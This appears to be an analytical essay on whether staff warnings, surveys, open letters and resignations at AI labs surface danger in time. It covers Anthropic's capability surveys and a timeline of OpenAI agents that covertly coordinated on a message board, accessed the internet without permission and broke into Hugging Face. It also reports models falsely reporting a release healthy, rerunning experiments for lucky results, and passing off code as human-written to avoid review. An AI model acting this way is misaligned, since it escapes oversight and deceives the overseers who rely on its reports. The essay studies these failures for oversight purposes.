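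British Columbia's government has also sued OpenAI and says one call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A call from OpenAI might have made them look again, or it might have added little to what they knew. Her ChatGPT messages would help show how clear the warning was, but the province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

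OpenAI had some reason to be reluctant to call the police. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff want to refer 1,000 accounts a year and that two of those users would otherwise attack someone. Police would then be sent to 998 people who weren't going to hurt anyone, and OpenAI says it weighs the distress and loss of privacy that this causes. But a referral is a fairly mild response, closer to an inspection than to a halt, so a low threshold makes sense. Requiring imminent danger also rules out anyone who will attack months later, however credible the threat.

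Banning the account was a weak substitute for referring it to the police, because the user opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026. According to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, the company now says it would refer the original account to the police if it found it today.

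### Six weeks before Hugging Face

OpenAI's monitoring at first missed the notes that its agents were passing to one another before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Some of its employees did see them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and press coverage of the company's technical report give this sequence:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
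- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team made repairs, and the tests resumed.
- **11 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face.
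- **17 July:** Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in the day before, and OpenAI got in touch as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).
- **20 July:** OpenAI, following up another alert, found that its own agents were responsible.

The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. A team elsewhere in the company had seen signs of both more than a month earlier. OpenAI's summary does not make clear whom that team told, or whether it was worried. The team may have raised an alarm that led to no action, or it may have thought the behaviour was just a curiosity, and each failure would need a different remedy.

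An outside investigation by three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did not settle the point. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the researchers had six days and that OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period starts about a month after the team's first observation, so what is public about late May comes from OpenAI alone.

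The decision on 27 June is easier to judge, because the people on call knew about the message board and had two weeks to spare, but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, unlike at Thiokol on the night before Challenger's launch.

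OpenAI now relies heavily on automated monitoring of its models' reasoning. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running then. The employees made their first observation about six weeks before the breach. But what they saw in May was milder and gave no sign of an attack on another company, so the comparison somewhat overstates the value of their early warning. OpenAI's estimate may also overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because the company improved the system using what it had learned from the incident.

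Axios quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary, published the same day, OpenAI wrote that they "should have".

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic runs filters that block its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the checks could not have stopped someone who wanted to build a weapon.

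A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of what the filters would have caught. The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic found the gap, and it mentions no employee or contractor who had raised it. A blogger's reading of the company's disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says only that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. In April 2026, the month the gap closed, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models. Anthropic contained that problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Its investigation of the tip may have exposed the missing filters, but this is a guess.

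Some people almost certainly saw the effects of the gap without recognising them. Anthropic later had a model search every message people had sent during the eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Those people were presumably used to working without the filters, or expected the model to answer. If so, an unblocked reply gave them no reason to suspect that ordinary contractors had the same access.

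Staff read the remaining 62 conversations and a sample of the exercises and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It also concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely.

Anthropic has found other failures late. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company noticed its models' hacking during tests only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that such an incident could happen. They wrote in a follow-up letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that Anthropic had not fully answered. Without a full answer, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's staff missed the danger or its managers missed a warning.

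### Alarms without a disaster

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The delay probably did not prevent much harm. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, and no visible wave of misuse followed. But by 2024 OpenAI was reporting that propagandists linked to several governments were using its much better models. The concern would count as a false alarm if it were judged on GPT-2 alone, but as a concern about the technology in general, it might count as an early warning with a lead time of about five years.

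The GPT-2 pause is also an unusual case of staff concern because the worried people ran the company and didn't have to persuade a reluctant manager. The pause cost OpenAI little, since GPT-2 was a research project with no paying customers. A company with billions of dollars depending on a launch would find the same caution much harder.

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, raised a concern about harm to a model. In autumn 2021, his job included checking whether LaMDA, a chatbot the company was developing, produced hateful or discriminatory language. While talking with LaMDA, he came to believe it was sentient, and in April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this. Google had ethicists and engineers review it, and they told him the evidence did not support the claim. The company put him on leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules. The Washington Post published the story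 that month, and Google dismissed him in July.

Most experts sided with Google. LaMDA had learned from human writing, so it would probably have talked about its feelings whether or not it had any. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reached Lemoine's conclusion. There is no agreed test for sentience, so nobody can prove Lemoine wrong, but the transcripts were poor evidence. In this case, the company checked a sincere and specific concern and rejected it for good reasons.

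The third warning may not have happened as reported. On 22 November 2023, just as Altman was returning to OpenAI, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before it dismissed him days earlier. They reportedly warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity, and one of Reuters' sources connected the discovery with Q*, a project that could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge then quoted a source who said the board never received one.

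A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it had resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That finding doesn't rule out a letter, but it makes it unlikely that a letter was decisive. According to later press reports, Q* led to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024 without a catastrophe. Nobody can judge the researchers' accuracy without the text. They were right if they wrote that the method would lead to rapid progress, but wrong if they wrote that this system was about to endanger humanity.

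### Where each warning failed

| Case | Who noticed | Who was told | Decision | What followed | Weak link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some expert testers, before launch | Those who decided on the launch | Launch | OpenAI withdrew it within days | Responding |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | About a dozen staff, June 2025 | Company leaders, by most accounts | Ban the account, do not call the police | Eight people killed | Responding |
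| Hugging Face, 2026 | A team in late May, on-call staff on 27 June | Unclear, but not the leaders of the July response | Continue the tests | Break-in on 11 July | Worrying or telling in May, responding in June |
| Anthropic's filters, 2025–26 | Nobody known, for eleven months | Nobody known | None until April 2026 | No clear misuse found | Noticing, as far as is known |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's own leaders and researchers | The public | Release in stages | Little sign of misuse | None, but the fear was early |
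| LaMDA, 2022 | Blake Lemoine | Google executives, then the press | Review and reject the claim | Most experts agreed with Google | The worry itself, probably |
| Letter on Q*, 2023 | Several researchers, reportedly | The board, in a disputed account | Unknown | No known disaster | Unknown |

An employee had noticed something wrong before each of the three harmful events at OpenAI. The concern reached people who could act on it in the GPT-4o case and, by most accounts, in the Tumbler Ridge case. They had plausible reasons for not acting on it, because the GPT-4o update had done well in tests and the Tumbler Ridge messages did not meet the rule for a referral. The employees who objected had only an impression or a judgement to set against those reasons. Roger Boisjoly was in the same position on the night before Challenger's launch.

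Concerns that nobody voiced leave no record, and warnings that a company heeded in time rarely become public, so the table can contain hardly any of either. It therefore doesn't show that AI companies have solved the problem of employees staying silent and now need only to respond better. The table also favours companies that publish their mistakes. Much of what is known about four of the seven cases comes from OpenAI's or Anthropic's own disclosures, and a lab that disclosed nothing would not appear.

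### What a quarterly survey would have caught

A survey can help only if it takes place after someone notices a problem and before it is too late to act. If a lab surveys its staff every 91 days, a warning that is useful for two weeks has about a 15% chance of coinciding with a survey. The two-week figure is invented for the GPT-4o update, but the real interval between testing and launch was probably not much longer, so a survey would most likely have missed the testers' concerns. It would also have been redundant, because the people who decided to launch already knew what the testers thought.

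At least two quarterly surveys would have fallen between June 2025 and Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. But if the leaders had already heard the employees' arguments, hearing them again in a survey would have changed little. A survey could have helped if the results went to someone with the power to reopen the decision, such as the board, and if it asked whether anyone had overruled a safety recommendation. A general question about worry would not have been enough, because a dozen people's answers barely change a company-wide average.

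Three or four surveys would have fallen within the eleven months when Anthropic's filters were off. A survey of employees would have left out the 50,000 people on the contractor platforms, most of whom presumably worked for vendors. Employees also would not have expressed worry about a gap they did not know existed. The question most likely to have revealed the gap was whether they knew of any safeguard that was switched off. Whoever created the internal setting might have mentioned it, and somebody might then have asked where else it applied.

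The Hugging Face attack is the case in which a survey had the best chance of giving early warning. The team made its observation about six weeks before the attack, so a quarterly survey had a roughly even chance of falling between the two. A survey that closed on 30 June would have left 11 days to read the answers and act. The petition that OpenAI's staff signed that July came after the attack, too late to warn of it. Any survey would have needed to ask what people had seen, because the team may not have been worried. A person would also have had to read the replies and look into the details to tell this team's report from one like Lemoine's, which was probably wrong.

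Even then, the survey would have been a slow way to pass on what the team already knew. If the team had reported the message board the day they saw it to someone with the authority to stop the tests, the warning would have arrived about a month before the survey closed.

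## Staff surveys in Anthropic's risk decisions

A company can ask employees for their views when it has a decision to make, rather than wait for them to raise a concern. In early 2026, Anthropic asked a small group of technical staff whether a new model could replace a junior researcher and used their answers to judge how dangerous the model was.

The survey covered what staff thought the model could do, not how worried they were. A survey of concern would still face most of the same problems. A few people would answer for many, they might know which answer the company preferred, someone would have to decide how many worrying answers counted as an alarm, and the company would summarise the results itself. The capability question should also have been easier to answer well than "how worried are you?", because it is more definite and someone can check the answer by giving the model the work.

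### The Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic tracks whether its models can do AI research, because a model that could might speed up AI development faster than the company's safety checks could adapt. In February 2026, one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Anthropic had been testing for this with automated tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that ability. On one task, it made the code 427 times faster using an experimental set-up. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the same code 300 times faster.

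Anthropic therefore based its decision primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to files, memory and other programs). Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of the company's models. For this one, Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because the heaviest users may have the work that is easiest to automate. It acknowledged that lighter users know less about the model.

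Eleven of the 16 said such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It had some reason to, because several of their answers conflicted with other things they had said, such as that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

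Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 (the document that describes a new model and its safety tests) includes the participants' first answers but gives the overall result as 0 of 16. The *Risk Report* (2026), published under the company's new safety policy, repeated only the final result, that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The report rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

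Anthropic had not set in advance how many people had to say yes for the model to count as over the threshold. It wrote only that it would broadly expect "many affirmative responses" across most or all parts of the company. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi wondered whether more than one yes would have been needed.

The survey probably affected Anthropic's actions less than its prominence suggests. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to meet a security standard, which it said it already met, and to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic said Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" and published such a case anyway. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic's original commitments would have required far more, probably a temporary halt to its AI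 development.

### What zero out of 16 can show

Suppose that Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random from its technical staff. If a share *p* of that staff would have said yes, the chance of getting no yeses at all is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%.

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 17% of the technical staff believing that the model could soon replace a junior colleague, or 170 people if there were 1,000 such staff. In the first set of answers, five of the 16 did not say "unlikely", which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 59%. The sample is so small that both results, though very different, are compatible with a true share of, say, 15%.

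The staff were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger by an amount that can't be calculated. Even a bigger survey would have measured only how many people held the view, which doesn't show whether they were right.

The survey lost more information through its answer options than through its small sample. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the published result would have been 0 of 16 whether all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40% or at 1%. As thezvi points out, Anthropic needed to rule the possibility out, and someone who thinks there is a 10% chance has not done so. In the worked example of a quarterly poll, a 14% chance of danger was enough to justify an outside inspection, but this form would have recorded 14% and zero as the same answer.

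### METR's review

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations, under a non-disclosure agreement, so that METR could review this part of the Risk Report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) grades each problem as minor, significant or critical. METR found no critical problems but thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

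| Problem with the survey | Details | METR's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | The lowest option covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Calibration | People judge poorly how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Missing answer | Anthropic counted one person who never answered directly as a "no" | Significant |
| Follow-up | Anthropic questioned only those whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
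| Framing | The title and wording hinted at the expected result | Minor |
| Sample size | Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| Reporting | The survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out "modest" | Minor |

The missing answer was from one of the five people Anthropic had contacted. This person never said that the model fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic judged that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it left the point out of an updated version.

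The correction makes little statistical difference, since zero of 15 is compatible with a rate of up to 18% instead of 17%. It matters more that the person left out of the total had at first given one of the five alarming answers, and the only one that Anthropic had failed to resolve.

Selective follow-up can distort a result even when every conversation is fair. If a company checks only the people who said yes, the number of yeses can fall but not rise. Suppose five people say yes and 11 say no, and one of the yeses and two of the noes misread the question. Checking everybody would give six yeses, while checking only the people who said yes would give four. METR, which had only summaries, saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but thezvi asked whether the conversations might have amounted to a reminder of how important it was not to say yes.

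The form was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and ASL-4 is the stricter level of safeguards that Anthropic was trying to rule out needing. It opened with a statement that staff's answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could lead staff to understate what the model could do, though it did not think it wrong to tell them the survey's purpose. A poll of employee concern would have the same fault if its heading implied that the company was ready to launch.

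METR had two further objections, which would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated other dangerous fields, such as weapons research, but had not argued for this. It had also treated full automation as the point where the danger begins. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, and a survey about whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect this.

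Despite this, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was substantially automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

METR's other evidence suggests that the five alarming answers were wrong and that the follow-up conversations made the result more accurate. But a procedure that only removes alarming answers will always look good when there is no danger. If a later model really could replace researchers, the same conversations might lead respondents who had correctly said so to change their answers.

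The review was also too late to affect the February release of Opus 4.6. METR's conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic had begun using internally on 24 February. METR was not fully independent either, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or ask for any redactions, and METR wants future reviews to drop the veto.

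### Estimating one's own speed

METR's doubts about calibration came from its own research. In a trial it published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

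These programmers were judging something they had just experienced many times. Anthropic's staff had a harder task because they had to predict what other people might achieve with a model after three months of improvements. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from people who had spent little time with the model.

The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, so it does not show that AI still slows programmers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data that pointed towards a speed-up but were hard to interpret, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The trial's lesson about self-report does not depend on how good the tools are. People who use AI all day can be wrong about whether it helps them at all, as well as about how much.

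The programmers overestimated how useful AI was. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have been too ready to say that the model could replace a colleague, and the survey would have produced false alarms. The framing and the follow-ups biased the answers in the opposite direction. Nobody knows how large either effect was, so the survey's result can't be corrected for them.

The survey also asked the 16 respondents how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity. Their estimates ranged from 30% (1.3 times as productive) to 700% (eight times), with a median of 100%. Some of that spread must reflect different jobs, but some probably came from different ideas of what "productivity" meant.

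### Mythos Preview and the fourfold estimate

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 but did not release to the general public, largely because of its hacking ability. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic did not question the participants further this time, but wrote that it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

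Staff's first answers hardly changed between the two models, with 5 of 16 (31%) for Opus 4.6 and 5 of 18 (28%) for Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview was far more capable. The headline result rose from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18 almost entirely because the Opus 4.6 figure was taken after follow-up conversations and the Mythos Preview figure was not. A change in procedure between two quarterly polls can therefore mislead a board as much as a change in wording.

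The stability of the first answers is odd. With samples this small, the true share could have risen considerably without the surveys showing it. The respondents may also have changed, or staff may have come to expect more of a junior researcher as the models took over more of the job. In any of these cases, the question was a poor way to detect a large change in what it was supposed to measure.

Anthropic gave the survey much less weight this time. It said only that the results were consistent with its conclusion that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, and it held that conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. The company had also changed the threshold, so that a model would now cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A "yes" to the question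 about junior researchers would therefore be much weaker evidence than before that a model had crossed the threshold, but a clear "no" would still help rule out the first possibility, because a model that can't replace junior staff can't replace everyone.

The main reason Anthropic gave was that its staff had used the model heavily in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. One official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how they worked. Such a judgement can draw on far more detail than a multiple-choice form, but it is much harder for an outsider to check, as Anthropic acknowledged. METR could find faults in the February survey because it could examine the form.

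To support the judgement, Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes, found by searching staff reports of problems. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even after asking it to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. These examples are better evidence than an opinion about replacing colleagues, because readers can see what happened. But Anthropic chose examples of failure, so they don't show how often the model succeeded.

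The company also investigated several early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. Anthropic acknowledged that it had concentrated on positive claims, which creates some selection bias. As in the February follow-up conversations, it checked the staff who thought the model was powerful more closely than those who did not.

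Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The average was about four times (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers). The company argued that AI progress had sped up by less than this, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. It estimated that progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift staff reported.

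Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company can tell what the figure means. It might mean that AI helps as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. Or it might mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. That would be much less impressive, since people may do some tasks only because AI makes them easy.

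The choice of meaning makes a large difference to the risk. In the post's rough model, the speed of AI research depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to the power 0.45. Better research accounts for two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest. If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

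(2/3) × 4^0.55 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76.

That is close to the doubling that would cross Anthropic's threshold, which the model reaches when staff work about 5.3 times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate implied a figure of around 40. The post's author guesses that the true speed-up in labour was only about 1.55, which by the same formula would make progress about 18% faster. The same survey result can therefore mean that the company is near its threshold or far below it, depending on how the respondents, perhaps 18 or so, interpreted one word.

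The Redwood post favors continued staff surveys, calling them probably one of the best ways to measure how much AI speeds up a lab's work, particularly for a model that outsiders cannot use. But it says Anthropic should publish the exact question and how long people spent on it, and that ideally a third party would run the same survey at every AI company. METR had recommended a larger sample, whereas the post prefers answers from employees who have thought carefully about the definitions over an unbiased sample.

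Outsiders can survey more people. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work. If nobody in a random sample of 349 gave a particular answer, the true share would probably be below 1%, compared with below 17% for a sample of 16. But a larger sample does not make people better at judging their own speed. If all 16 programmers in METR's trial overestimated the benefit of AI, surveying 349 programmers with the same bias would have measured their mistaken estimate more precisely without correcting it.

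### What took the survey's place

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was relying more on evidence other than staff surveys. The AI research section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, has no separate heading for a staff survey, though Anthropic may still have been surveying staff. The section does have headings for internal measures of how much AI speeds up research, outside testing, and examples of Mythos 5's work. In one example, the model reported that a software release was healthy without checking it properly. In another, it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

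Anthropic listed the second example as a shortcoming compared with human researchers, but it would interest a board because it is also an attempt to deceive a safety check. Staff who answered only the question about replacing colleagues would have had no place to mention it.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report included a new test called CoBench. According to thezvi, it measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of real problems that Anthropic has already solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally scored 62.8%. thezvi also writes that substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say that AI could potentially replace junior employees within several months. If so, staff answers had changed a lot since February, when the result was 0 of 16.

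By then, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Unlike an employee's answer, which can change in conversation, a CoBench score depends on whether the model found the known cause. The 85% threshold is still a matter of judgement, but Anthropic set it before any of these models had reached it. It never set a number of yes answers that would count as an alarm.

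## Resignations, open letters and leaks as signals to outsiders

Outsiders know about Anthropic's staff surveys only because Anthropic published the results. Customers, investors and regulators usually have to rely on what employees make public themselves, in a signed letter, a resignation post or a conversation with a reporter. All three were common among employees of frontier labs in the second half of 2026.

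### Exit, voice and cost

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that is getting worse (exit) and staying to try to change it (voice). When leaving is easy, fewer people complain. Those who care most about quality often leave first, which deprives the organisation of its best critics. AI researchers can leave very easily because rival labs are eager to hire them, so labs may lose some of the people whose answers would be most useful in a staff poll.

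Outsiders can judge whether someone who resigns or signs a letter is sincere partly by what that person gave up. Anyone can post that AI is dangerous, but few people would give up a large sum to say so if they didn't believe it. A sacrifice is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a statement alone, but it doesn't show that the belief is correct. Blake Lemoine, for example, lost his job at Google after publicly claiming that LaMDA was sentient, which most experts thought was mistaken.

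Cost also works like a high alarm threshold: it deters insincere and mildly worried people, but outsiders miss more of the real warnings.

### How many people signed

"A Right to Warn", a June 2024 letter about confidentiality agreements, had 13 signatories, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Thirteen people are too few to show how common a view is, but it is telling that the six who signed anonymously included all four who still worked at OpenAI.

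Two years later, far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing, or "pacing", the automation of AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories on launch day, 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The count soon reached 1,171 and, according to Willison (2026), 1,324 by 2 August. A copy of the launch-day list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Readers have to trust the organisers about where the anonymous signatories, 24% of the total, work.

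An open letter normally doesn't give the size of the group its signatories came from, but Andrew Trask worked it out from LinkedIn on the evening of the launch. The blogger thezvi reproduces the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Endorsed the letter; chief executive signed |
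| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Endorsed the letter; chief scientist signed |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | No immediate comment; head of AI safety signed |

These shares are approximate. Trask counted signatories by searching the web page for company names, which may count some people twice, and the launch-day copy has slightly lower totals. The Google row probably divides signatories from all of Google by the staff of Google DeepMind alone. The list includes people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company, so the share of DeepMind's own staff who signed is presumably below 1.9%.

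The shares of staff who signed are best read as a minimum for how many were concerned. Some of the 90% of Anthropic's staff who did not sign may have been worried but missed the letter, disliked the idea of government involvement or thought the text too weak. Not everyone who signed had inside knowledge of the danger. The list includes a recruiter and an account executive as well as people who lead pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

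### What a signature meant

The organisers seem to have gained signatures by keeping the text mild. thezvi admired the wording because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk or believing it was time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the text was "softpedaling". He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of test environments today or machines that replace humanity later. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could sign the same sentence as someone who puts it at 90%. The lowest option on Anthropic's survey form also let people with different views give the same answer.

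The comments some signatories added are more informative than the signatures. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had worked on capability evaluations for three years and was therefore in a position to notice a change, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock". But only 70 of the launch-day signatories had left a public comment, and most comments on the site are about the industry as a whole.

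The letter also launched a week after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which had already alarmed the public. Most of the signatures appeared on the first day, so the organisers had probably collected many beforehand, perhaps some before the disclosure. David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), said that many people probably signed out of "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes. The letter came too late to warn of that attack, but it may still prove to be an early warning about automated AI research, the danger it names.

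### When the boss signs too

Management at Anthropic and OpenAI had made it quite safe for employees to sign the letter. Both companies officially endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

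Endorsement of an open letter by a company's leaders can increase the number of signatures while making each one weaker evidence of serious worry. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 400 are seriously worried. If signing is risky, perhaps 10% of the worried and 1% of the others sign. That gives 46 signatures, 87% of them from worried people. If the chief executive signs first, perhaps 30% of the worried and 15% of the others sign. That gives 210 signatures, but only 57% are from worried people, not very far above the 40% in the company as a whole.

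The actual shares of employees who signed follow the order of leaders' endorsement, with Anthropic highest and Google lowest. This is consistent with leaders' approval making signing less risky, but Anthropic also attracts people who already fear AI, and the organisers may have known more people there. The 267 anonymous signatures suggest that some employees still felt signing was risky, though some may have wanted anonymity for reasons unrelated to their employer.

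### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's name is on the launch-day copy of the letter. Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, the pretraining researcher announced his resignation from Anthropic, moving from what Hirschman called voice to what he called exit. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly".

The way he left is strong evidence that he meant what he said. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He kept his shares in OpenAI, so an outsider might suspect him of helping a rival. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, writing that its staff had not absorbed what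 was at stake, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry.

Few public warnings that year required as much sacrifice as Coxon's, but his is weak evidence about the state of Anthropic that month. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. His other main objection was that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. Neither objection gives a board or a regulator a fault to inspect.

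Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that Hubinger's figure is close to one that AI researchers gave in a 2022 survey. The figure therefore indicates a level of fear, but not necessarily that fear has risen recently.

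Marks's statement is more useful because a lab could check it by comparing the answers of senior and junior staff in an anonymous poll. If he is right that senior staff are more worried, it may be because they see more. They may also have joined when the company was smaller and recruited more heavily among people who feared AI.

### Is one resignation unusual?

A company of thousands will lose some worried people even when nothing new is wrong. Suppose that a lab normally has two public resignations over safety a year, arriving at random, and that in dangerous periods the rate doubles. The chance of at least one in a quarter is then

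1 − *e*^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

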